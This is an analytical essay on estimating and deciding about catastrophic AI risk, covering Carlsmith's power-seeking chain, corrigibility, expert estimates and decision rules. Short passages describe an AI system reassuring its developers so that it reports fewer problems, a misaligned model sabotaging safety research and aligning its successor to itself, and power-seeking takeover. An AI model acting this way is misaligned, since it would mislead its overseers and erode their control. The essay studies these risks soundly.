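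Cross and colleagues extend this reasoning to systems that have already passed a demanding alignment check. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and the check guarantees that the system values all but a small share of them exactly as people do. As the system becomes more powerful, it increasingly brings about the states it values most. Cross and colleagues call its values catastrophic if this drives human value to its lowest possible level.

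They prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a single error can be enough to cause a catastrophe. A larger version of their railway example, with 20 switches, would have about a million possible settings. A system could agree with people about every setting except the worst one, value that one most, and choose it. Checking 1,000 settings at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the error. If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic system must be wrong about all of those as well as the worst state.

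In a second model, the world can vary continuously, and the check allows small differences in value everywhere and large ones in a small share of cases. However strict the check is, some catastrophic set of values will pass it. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a very narrow spike to human values at the worst possible state, so that the system values that state most. They also consider systems that care about all the right things but weigh them differently. A restaurant's AI that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

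Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic values can pass the check, but they caution that they have not shown that training is likely to produce such values. They consider the spike unnatural and expect the most natural values that pass a strict check to be well aligned. To calculate a probability, assessors would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. Training may favour simple values, but Cross and colleagues point out that the resulting probabilities depend heavily on how one measures simplicity. Their theorems are a good reason not to treat a high rate of agreement as proof of safety, but they do not justify raising the 11% by any particular amount.

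The results also depend on extreme optimisation. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best options rather than always taking the very best. With 20 switches, a quantilizer that chose from the top 1% of settings would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of causing the crash. This is a large improvement for one decision, but the risk would build up over many decisions.

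### Near misses that are worse than extinction

A nearly aligned system might do more harm than one that is indifferent to people. An indifferent system might kill people because they were in its way. A system that valued keeping people alive but was wrong about what makes life good might keep them in terrible conditions indefinitely. The crash in the railway example has the same structure, since the system understands the settings well but ranks the worst one highest.

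Something similar has happened on a small scale. In 2019, OpenAI researchers reported that a coding error had reversed the reward while they were training a language model on human preferences. They had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it. A random error would probably have produced nonsense, but this one caused a specific harm because the researchers had described what they wanted to avoid.

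Near misses make it harder to say that more alignment is always better. Suppose that extinction has a value of 0, a good future 100, and a future of extreme suffering −1,000. A method that raises the chance of a good future by ten percentage points adds 10 to the expected value. If it also raises the chance of extreme suffering by one percentage point, it subtracts 10, which cancels the benefit.

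Such a near miss requires a specific error, so it seems less likely than a failure that simply neglects people, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much less likely. The 3.3% in the invented example includes both extinction and near misses in which people permanently lose control, without separating the two.

### Systems that help correct their own errors

Small errors would matter less if an AI system helped people find and fix them. A corrigible system would do this, because it accepts correction and tries to keep people informed and in control. Christiano argues that a roughly corrigible system would tend to become more corrigible over time, because it would tell people about flaws it noticed and help them build better successors. People would then need only to make the first system roughly corrigible, and it would help them correct the remaining errors.

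Whether this works depends on how the errors change from one generation to the next. If the first generation has an error of 20% on some measure and each generation helps remove half of what remains, the error falls to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. If each generation instead increases the error by half, it grows to 30%, then 45%, then 68%. Christiano claims that many starting points lead to shrinking errors, but nobody has tested this on systems capable of taking over.

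Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives the idea some support. If people keep updating the system's objective to cover whatever currently matters most, they can make steady gains even though every version leaves something out. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't hinder their updates. If the system could waste resources, the best guarantee people could get would come from switching it off immediately. Holding every omitted attribute constant would also prevent the losses, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

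Corrigibility can make errors in a system's other values easier to fix. It helps much less with errors in corrigibility itself, because those errors can block their own correction, just as Viking 1's antenna problem kept it from receiving a repair. For example, a system that sincerely wants its developers' approval might learn to get it by reassuring them. It would then report fewer problems whether or not it had fewer.

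The assessors in the invented example could therefore lower the 30% if they had evidence that the system would still accept correction after both methods failed. They have no such evidence, because they would be relying on those same methods to make the system accept correction, so they keep the 3.3%.

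## Putting the steps into one probability

The assessors in the invented example reached 3.3% by multiplying the chances of three steps: both methods fail, nobody notices in time, and people cannot reverse the damage. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the risk from AI as a whole in the same way. He considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. He lists six premises that together lead to catastrophe by 2070, and gives each a credence that assumes the earlier premises are true.

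| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
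| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that do not fit all the premises. His uncertainty about the first two premises roughly halves the result, so someone certain of both who kept his other numbers would get about 10%. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

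The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Carlsmith gets about 1% with low but defensible credences, and about 40% with high ones. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

### The trouble with long chains

Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating is unreliable because almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough stages and gives each a moderate probability. He calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the Alignment Forum, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at no more than 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers then implied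 at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

The 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in 2015. Silver's error was in the later stages, because a candidate who had already surprised everyone four times was probably stronger than he had thought.

Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis of this fallacy. People often forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened, and even when they remember, they change their minds less than they would if they had seen those stages happen. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Since most people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%, every extra stage lowers the final probability, which gives a sceptic a reason to add more stages.

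Soares makes the same objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Someone who gives every step a 50% chance will get 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspects it comes more from the method than from the evidence. His own credences for a three-premise version of the argument are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With all six premises, he got 69%. He took the drop as a sign that even he had not raised his credences in the later premises enough.

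Carlsmith's three-premise version also gives about 5%. But he tried to keep his numbers consistent across versions, so the match is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference.

Multiplication is still correct if each probability assumes all the earlier steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose an assessor has 50% credence that alignment is hard and 50% that it is easy. A catastrophe requires three steps, each of which has an 80% chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. However, if the first step happens, the assessor's credence that alignment is hard should rise to 80%, which makes the chance of the second step 68%. If that happens too, the chance of the third is 76%. The correct answer is therefore 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76,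 or 26%, about twice the 12.5% from treating the steps separately.

In reply to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some outcomes do require several things to happen, such as someone winning the lottery and soon afterwards being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. If one factor links several steps, he recommends making that factor its own premise. In Silver's case, that premise might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith accepts that rapid AI progress or general incompetence could link some of his own premises, and he considered raising the probability of the fifth for this reason. But he sees no obvious connection between how hard alignment is and how well society responds.

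Soares also objects that Carlsmith makes catastrophe depend on a chain of conditions, while survival needs only one of them to fail. Someone could also write a chain for survival. If survival required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture, with chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be only 22.5%. Soares offers these numbers only as an illustration, and Carlsmith answers that people might survive without meeting all three conditions. That answer seems right. Asking whether each condition is necessary also supports much of Carlsmith's own chain, since almost any AI takeover would include enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound but doubts that routes to catastrophe outside his premises account for most of the risk.

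Listing alternative routes can push an estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. An assessor who gives each of ten routes to catastrophe a 10% chance and adds up the chances will conclude that catastrophe is certain, even if all ten routes depend on the same event and the real chance is 10%.

Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that people never use chains. Kaufman notes that companies routinely estimate how many people will complete a process by multiplying the rates for its steps, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the total. But those companies can measure each rate, and there are no past AI takeovers to measure. For Carlsmith's question, a chain is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling who is right.

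### Averaging over levels of difficulty

If the steps all depend on one unknown factor, assessors can estimate the chance of success for each value of that factor, then average the estimates, weighting each by how likely they think that value is. For alignment, the obvious factor is how hard the problem is. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of difficulty with five levels: trivial, as hard as the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, as hard as P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

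The table shows how the assessors in the example could have reached their 80%. It gives their credence in each level and the chance, at that level, that one of the developer's methods holds for all five generations. All the numbers are invented.

| Difficulty | Credence | Chance that one method holds | Contribution to the chance that it fails | Contribution to the chance that both methods fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
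| Trivial | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Steam engine | 30% | 90% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Apollo | 25% | 80% | 5% | 1% |
| P versus NP | 10% | 30% | 7% | 4.9% |
| Impossible | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 80% | 20% | 11.2% |

The last column assumes that the second method has the same chances as the first and that the two fail independently at each level. Both still fail about 11% of the time, close to what the assessors estimated earlier. The shared cause of failure here is that alignment turns out to be hard.

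The table also shows that if both methods fail, the assessors' credence in the two hardest levels should rise from 15% to 88%, because most joint failures happen at those levels. Their estimate that 30% of joint failures would be irreversible therefore has to describe a world where alignment is probably very hard, and where people may also find a failure harder to notice or correct. If they pictured a world of average difficulty when they chose the 30%, the 3.3% is too low.

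### Where researchers place the problem

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in alignment methods, uses Olah's scale in *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks current models are quite well aligned. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, he would put alignment at the steam-engine level or below. But he argues that little evidence so far rules out the Apollo level. People can still check the work of today's models by reading it, so developers have not yet had to oversee a system whose work is too complex for them to judge. He is somewhat sceptical that the problem is as hard as P versus NP, but thinks it could be close.

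Some of the evidence has led Hubinger to lower his estimate of the chance that initial training on text would produce a coherent misaligned system, from 5–10% to 1–5%. This does little to change his overall view, because he never expected most of the danger to come from that stage.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso is more optimistic. Transformer reports that he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, and that each aligned model can help them align a successor that is only slightly smarter. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope, but he worries that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself, even if it couldn't take over the world directly.

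Hubinger also argues that the gap between successive models is growing, because AI progress is exponential. A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, replied that progress on that index is roughly linear. Both can be right, because the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially, which means its logarithm has grown linearly. Neither measure directly shows how much harder the next model will be to oversee.

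One commenter on Hubinger's post places the problem much further along the scale, saying alignment is probably much harder than P versus NP. Hubinger had also written that he would probably prefer the values Claude 3 Opus would have after ideal reflection to those of a typical person. Another commenter answered that the model had come at most a millionth of the way towards matching them. People who disagree this much about what developers have already achieved are unlikely to agree about how much work is left.

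Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer in early 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. He thinks alignment is solvable but not yet solved. That view fits any level of difficulty from the steam engine to P versus NP, depending on how much work remains.

### Doubt about the argument itself

All the calculations so far assume that the analysis is sound. In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that people who estimate very small risks should also allow for mistakes in their own reasoning. One of their examples was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. If a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious flaw, the chance of a flaw matters far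 more than the original estimate.

If X is a catastrophe and A is the claim that the analysis is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The assessors in the invented example think there is a 10% chance that their analysis is unsound. Perhaps they have overlooked a whole type of failure, or their picture of how an AI system pursues goals is wrong. In that case they would have to fall back on a much rougher judgement, and they put the risk at 30%. The probability of catastrophe is then

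0.033 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 6%

Half of the 6% total comes from the 10% chance that the analysis is unsound. If the developer added safeguards that cut the 3.3% to 0.33%, the total would fall only to 3.3%, since the assessors could be wrong about those safeguards too. A careful outside review that halved the chance of an unsound analysis would lower the total to 4.6%.

The 30% is the weakest number in the calculation, because the assessors cannot derive it from an analysis they assume is wrong. If they thought the risk would be only 1% when the analysis is wrong, their doubt would lower the total slightly, to 3.1%. Doubt tends to raise very small estimates and lower very large ones. An assessor who calculated a 95% risk, with the same 10% doubt and the same 30% risk if the analysis is wrong, would end up with 88.5%.

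Carlsmith has two doubts of this kind about his own argument. It feels to him like one very specific way for the future to go, and he thinks such visions usually turn out to be wrong. The people he discusses the subject with most are also unusually worried about it, which may have influenced him. He tried to allow for both doubts in his credences, so someone who applied the formula to his 5% should not count them again. Similarly, the 10% in the example should cover only mistakes that the assessors did not already consider when they chose the 80%, 60% and 50%.

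### Where extra work changes most

Alignment work might improve the chance of success a lot or hardly at all, depending on how high that chance already is. One way to describe this is with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance (odds of 1:1) to 67% (2:1). But it raises a 1% chance (1:99) only to about 2%, and a 99% chance only to 99.5%.

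The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, makes this easier to picture, because every doubling adds the same amount. If x is the log-odds of success, using natural logarithms, then

P(success) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If each unit of safety work adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, the probability of success follows an S-shaped curve, which Yudkowsky and others call the logistic success curve. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%, so work raises the chance of success most when that chance is already near 50%. When success is very unlikely, even a large improvement leaves it unlikely.

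Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. It distinguishes optimistic scenarios, in which existing methods are nearly enough, from intermediate ones that require much more work and pessimistic ones in which alignment is essentially impossible. Anthropic expects safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios, but thinks it could still provide evidence for halting development in pessimistic ones. It also warns that a pessimistic scenario might look optimistic until someone builds very powerful systems, so a developer may not know which kind of work is needed.

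The invented table shows how to apply the curve when the difficulty is unknown. Suppose that extra research doubles the odds that the first method holds at every level where success is neither certain nor impossible. The chance rises from 90% to 95% at the steam-engine level, from 80% to 89% at the Apollo level, and from 30% to 46% at the P versus NP level. The gain is largest at the P versus NP level, but the Apollo level contributes more to the total because the assessors think it is more likely. Overall, the chance that the method holds rises from 80% to about 85%. Doubling the odds of the overall 80% directly would give 89%, which is too high because extra research cannot help if alignment is trivial or impossible.

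These conclusions depend on the assumption that doubling the odds of success takes the same amount of work whatever the starting odds, and nobody has measured whether it does. If success instead requires a single discovery, and each year of research has a 5% chance of making it, a year's work adds about 5 percentage points when the chance of success is 1%, but only 2.5 points when it is 50%. Research would then matter most when success looked least likely, the opposite of what the logistic curve suggests.

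Percentage points may also be the wrong measure when failure is catastrophic. Raising the chance of safety from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point, but it halves the risk.

### How far expert estimates diverge

Researchers have published very different probabilities, some of which answer different questions. The figures for Dalrymple, Amodei and Greenblatt come from Transformer.

| Person | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
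|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
| Nate Soares, replying to Carlsmith | The same, by Carlsmith's three premises | 77% |
| David Dalrymple, January 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI, even with no further progress on alignment | 5–8%, previously 40–50% |
| Dario Amodei | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
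| Ryan Greenblatt | Existential risk from misalignment, given political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety | 7% |

Greenblatt's 7% and Dalrymple's 5–8% are similar figures based on nearly opposite assumptions about future effort. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, so his 7% describes a world where people try much harder. Amodei's figure could include outcomes that are neither extinction nor a loss of control. Averaging these numbers, or treating the lowest and highest as limits on the true risk, would be a mistake.

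Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates can be compared most directly because they use the same premises. Their odds of catastrophe, about 1:19 and 3.3:1 respectively, differ by a factor of about 64. To move from Carlsmith's 5% to Soares's view, someone would need six independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Much of their disagreement concerns questions that the next few years may partly answer, such as how suddenly AI abilities will improve and whether society will respond to early disasters. Soares expects few warnings that are serious but survivable, and thinks society would waste them anyway. In his replies, Carlsmith points to the strong public reaction to nuclear accidents that did much less damage.

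Dalrymple's change of mind was also large, with his odds falling roughly twelvefold. He thinks current models are more aligned than he had expected, and he is optimistic about using AI to oversee stronger AI. That may be good evidence, but such a large shift in one person's estimate is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

These estimates don't amount to a survey, because the people who gave them all chose to work on AI, and the estimates attracted attention partly because they were surprising. But the spread does show that informed people can reach very different conclusions from much the same evidence, so a developer who cites a single expert is choosing which answer to report. The assessors in the example also can't simply replace their 6% with one of these figures, since the 6% covers five generations from a single developer, while the experts were estimating the risk from every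 developer in the world.

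## Deciding whether a chance of success is high enough

The developer can't decide whether to deploy the system from the assessors' 6% estimate alone, because how much risk is acceptable depends on how good success would be and what would happen if the system weren't deployed. A patient might accept a 6% risk of dying in an operation that could cure a fatal disease, but refuse the same risk for cosmetic surgery.

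Let S be the value of success, H the value of holding back and p the probability of catastrophe, and give catastrophe a value of 0. Going ahead then has an expected value of (1 − p)S, which is more than H if

p < 1 − H/S

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and holding back have equal expected value.

Suppose success is worth 100 and catastrophe is worth 0. Going ahead with a 6% risk of catastrophe then has an expected value of 94. If holding back is worth 60, the break-even risk is 40%, so going ahead has the higher expected value. If holding back is worth 99, the break-even risk is only 1%, so holding back has the higher expected value.

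A precise estimate of the risk is therefore useful only when the risk is near the break-even point. With H at 60, the developer would go ahead whether the risk was 3.3%, 6% or 30%. With H at 95, the break-even risk is 5%, so the decision depends on whether the assessors include doubt about their own analysis, which raised their estimate from 3.3% to 6%.

H is high when waiting keeps most of the later benefit. If the developer could wait a few years for a much safer method and lose only 1% of the benefit, H would be close to 99. If no better method was likely to appear, holding back would mean permanently giving up much of what AI could offer, and H might be 60.

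Holding back can also be risky. If a rival would then deploy a system with a 30% risk of catastrophe, H could be no more than about 70, and the developer's break-even risk would be at least 30%. This is a dangerous argument, because every developer in a race can use the others' recklessness to justify its own. In *Existential risk and growth* (2024), Aschenbrenner and Trammell give a different reason why delay may not be safe. Faster progress means people spend less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones. But they accept that this benefit can disappear if policy is bad enough or if speed itself adds enough risk.

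The value of 0 for catastrophe is also an assumption. The earlier example used a value of −1,000 for a future of extreme suffering. If one catastrophe in ten were like that and the rest were worth 0, the average catastrophe would be worth −100. The break-even risk would then be (S − H)/(S + 100), which lowers it from 40% to 20%.

### Rules that give more weight to the worst outcome

By expected value, a 6% chance of losing everything is no worse than a sure loss of 6%. Many people would much rather have the sure loss. The philosopher Lara Buchak points out in *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012) that the standard theory does not let people care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as the worst thing that could happen.

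The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Going ahead could end in catastrophe, worth 0, while holding back is worth 60 or 99, so maximin favours holding back in both cases. But it would do the same if the risk were one in a billion, however much good the system could do. It also gives no guidance if a rival might cause a catastrophe anyway, because then both options have the same worst outcome.

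Minimax regret compares each result with the best result the developer could have had. If the developer goes ahead and a catastrophe follows, the regret is H, the value it would have kept by holding back. If it holds back when the system would have worked, the regret is 100 − H. Under this rule, the developer picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, so it holds back whenever H is above 50. With H at 60, the maximum regrets are 60 for going ahead and 40 for holding back.

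Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, and adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option it selects. Suppose the developer could also rush the system out with no safeguards, which would be worth 130 if all went well and −500 if not. With a 6% risk, rushing has an expected value of 92, less than going ahead normally, and its maximum regret is 560. But adding this option raises the regret of holding back from 40 to 70, so minimax regret now favours going ahead normally.

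Buchak's own theory, risk-weighted expected utility, leaves the probabilities unchanged but lets people give more weight to bad outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The expected number of new species is higher at the second reserve, 50 against 49, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

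The theory starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. As a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* sets out, the formula is

value = Σ r(Pᵢ)(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

Here the outcomes are ordered from worst to best, uᵢ is the value of outcome i, Pᵢ is the chance of doing at least that well, and r turns that chance into a weight. If r leaves each chance unchanged, the result is the expected value. A cautious person might square the chance instead. The second reserve is then worth 0.5² × 100, or 25 species.

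With the same squared weight, going ahead in the invented example is worth 0.94² × 100, or 88.4, instead of its expected value of 94. Going ahead is still the better choice when H is 60, and holding back is still better when H is 99. The rule gives a different answer from expected value only when H is between 88.4 and 94. The break-even risk becomes 1 − √(H/S), which is 22.5% when H is 60 and 0.5% when H is 99.

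| Rule | H = 60 | H = 90 | H = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Go ahead | Go ahead | Hold back |
| Maximin | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| Minimax regret | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| Risk-weighted, with squared chances | Go ahead | Hold back | Hold back |

The most serious objection to risk weighting is that a possible event can change which option the rule favours, even if the event would have the same result whatever the developer does. Suppose H is 90, so the rule favours holding back. Now add a 50% chance that another company's safe system will soon arrive and give a value of 100 either way. The developer's decision matters only if that system doesn't arrive, and in that case the options are the same as before. Yet the rule now values going ahead at 94.1 and holding back at 92.5. The developer would plan to go ahead, then want to hold back on learning that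 the other system had not arrived.

Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that most people also violate this principle in a well-known example, the Allais paradox, but adds that what people do may not settle what is rational. Pettigrew had earlier argued against Buchak's theory in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2020), claiming that the standard theory can accommodate all the same preferences. The practical difference for the developer is fairly small, because the two rules agree unless the decision is close.

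### How much risk economic growth could justify

The values of S and H so far have been made up. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024, the economist Charles Jones tries to derive them from standard economic assumptions about how people value income and survival.

In his first model, people can run an advanced AI for as long as they like and then switch it off. Each year of use makes everyone 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

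δ × v(c) ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them relative to further growth. They should stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10.

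How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones measures this with γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises from 6 to 10 only once people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and they should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is.

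Curvature matters so much because it can put a ceiling on well-being. With γ at 2, the model gives today's average American a well-being of 6, where 0 is death. Doubling that person's consumption raises it to 6.5, and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9. No amount of wealth could raise it above 7, so this person has much more to lose by dying than to gain by getting richer.

Jones's second model is closer to the developer's decision. Society either adopts AI permanently, with a one-off risk of extinction, or never adopts it and continues to grow at 2% a year. The break-even formula again gives the highest acceptable risk, which is one minus the ratio of the value of a future without AI to the value of a future with it. If AI made consumption unlimited at once, and life without AI stayed as it is now, the break-even risk with γ at 2 would be 1 − 6/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth would achieve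 half of that improvement anyway, once Jones discounts the future, so the break-even risk falls to about 7%.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Better health raises the acceptable risk much more than unlimited wealth does. If AI also halved the death rate, people would live for 200 years on average instead of 100, and the acceptable risk with γ at 2 and 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can directly offset a risk of death. On these assumptions, the 6% risk in the invented example would be too high for an AI that only made people richer, but easily acceptable for one that also doubled their lifespan.

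Jones does not offer these figures as policy advice, and he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%. The most important limit for the developer is that his second model compares building AI now with never building it. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay until further work can no longer lower the risk. If waiting a decade would give people the same longer lives at a smaller risk, H is much higher than in his model, and accepting a 29% risk would be reckless.

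Other work also strengthens the case for caution. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds ordinary 2% growth to Jones's first model, which assumed no growth when the AI was off. In one case, this shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI that would bring fast growth and then certainly cause extinction on a known date. In one calculation, with a moderate utility curvature of 1.5, the AI is worth accepting only if extinction comes at least 196 years after it takes over. The minimum wait is longer if people are more patient or more averse to risk.

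### Precaution and the cost of trusting too soon

The precautionary principle offers a way to act without precise probabilities. Under the version that Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Their conclusion is about regulation in general, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether 6% is too much.

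The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives a more precise version, which recommends maximin only under conditions he adapts from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options must have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so the principle does not apply to absurd fears. These limits avoid the main objection to maximin because the rule no longer applies to every gamble.

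Gardiner's principle plausibly applies if H is 99, because the developer could gain only one more point by going ahead, but probably not if H is 60, because the developer would care a great deal about the other 40 points. It is less clear whether the assessors' probabilities are reliable. They estimate 6%, but half of that comes from a rough guess about the risk if their analysis is wrong.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to stronger versions of the precautionary principle because precautions have risks too. A rule against any action that might cause serious harm would forbid both releasing the AI system and withholding a system that might cure diseases. Sunstein still supports special precautions against catastrophe when nobody can assign probabilities, as long as people weigh the downsides of those precautions. For irreversible harm, he compares precaution to buying an option, because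 people give something up now to keep a choice open for later. This reasoning applies to the developer only if holding back preserves the chance to deploy later.

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), Buchak argues that policy should put more weight on the worse possible consequences while still putting some weight on the better ones. Her approach often leads to the same recommendations as the precautionary principle, but it can rule out a precaution if it is expensive enough.

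Precaution can also guide which alignment methods to trust. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) compares two mistakes researchers could make. Rejecting a method that would have worked delays the benefits of AI, while trusting one that fails could deprive humanity of its whole future. Worley concludes that researchers should prefer the first mistake, all else being equal, and applies the same reasoning to the philosophical assumptions behind a method. For example, if nobody can know whether objective moral facts exist, developers should make the assumption that would do the least damage if wrong.

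The break-even formula shows how large this difference is. With H at 99, wrongly trusting a method loses 99 and wrongly rejecting it loses 1, so the developer should be more than 99% sure that going ahead will not end in catastrophe. With H at 60, the losses are 60 and 40, and being more than 60% sure is enough. Wrongly trusting a method is still worse, but by much less. Worley's conclusion therefore depends on assuming that rejecting a good method only delays success. Someone who has used the break-even formula should not add a further margin for this reason, because the formula already includes the losses from both mistakes.

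### When caution favours extinction

Risk aversion usually makes people more reluctant to gamble with humanity's survival, but Pettigrew shows that it can make them less reluctant if some futures are worse than extinction. In his example, a donor can give money to reduce the risk of extinction, give it to a charity that works towards a peaceful end to humanity, or do nothing. There is a one in 100,000 chance of a very long and happy future, and a one in ten million chance of an equally long future of misery. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good, and extinction is close to neutral.

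On expected value, preventing extinction is clearly best, because it raises the chance of the happy future by more than it raises the chance of the miserable one. But suppose a moderately risk-averse donor weights each chance by raising it to the power of 1.5. The happy future then counts as if its chance were about one in 32 million, and the miserable future as if its chance were about one in seven million. The miserable future now outweighs the happy one, so on this theory the donor should give to the charity that works towards extinction.

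Pettigrew does not conclude that anyone should act on this. He thinks many people will see it as a reason to reject the assumptions about value behind it, and he remains undecided. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even a very risk-averse person might do better to reduce the chance of a miserable future directly. That seems right where people have such an option. For the developer, it means paying attention to near misses as well as extinction, since a rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcome can lead to almost any recommendation if the assessors have misjudged which outcome is worst.

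### Tiny probabilities and a risk of several percent

Some people dismiss arguments about extinction because they seem to rely on tiny probabilities of enormous losses. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. You think the promise has a one in a trillion chance of being true, but the stranger can always offer a reward so large that giving up the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people conclude that this reasoning is flawed, and some think we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities.

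A 6% risk is very different from this. It is roughly the chance of rolling a double with two dice and then a five or a six with one more. People buy insurance against much less likely events, and no airline would fly a plane with a 6% chance of crashing. The case for holding back doesn't require enormous values either. With H at 99 and S at 100, the developer risks a great deal to gain very little, which would be a bad bet even with ordinary amounts of money. Someone could still argue that the true risk is far below 6%, but that is a disagreement about the evidence.

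The objection is stronger against one person's effort to reduce the risk. A researcher might spend a career on AI safety and lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, but the researcher's work would almost certainly make no difference. Someone who ignores chances of one in a million would say the career was not worthwhile.

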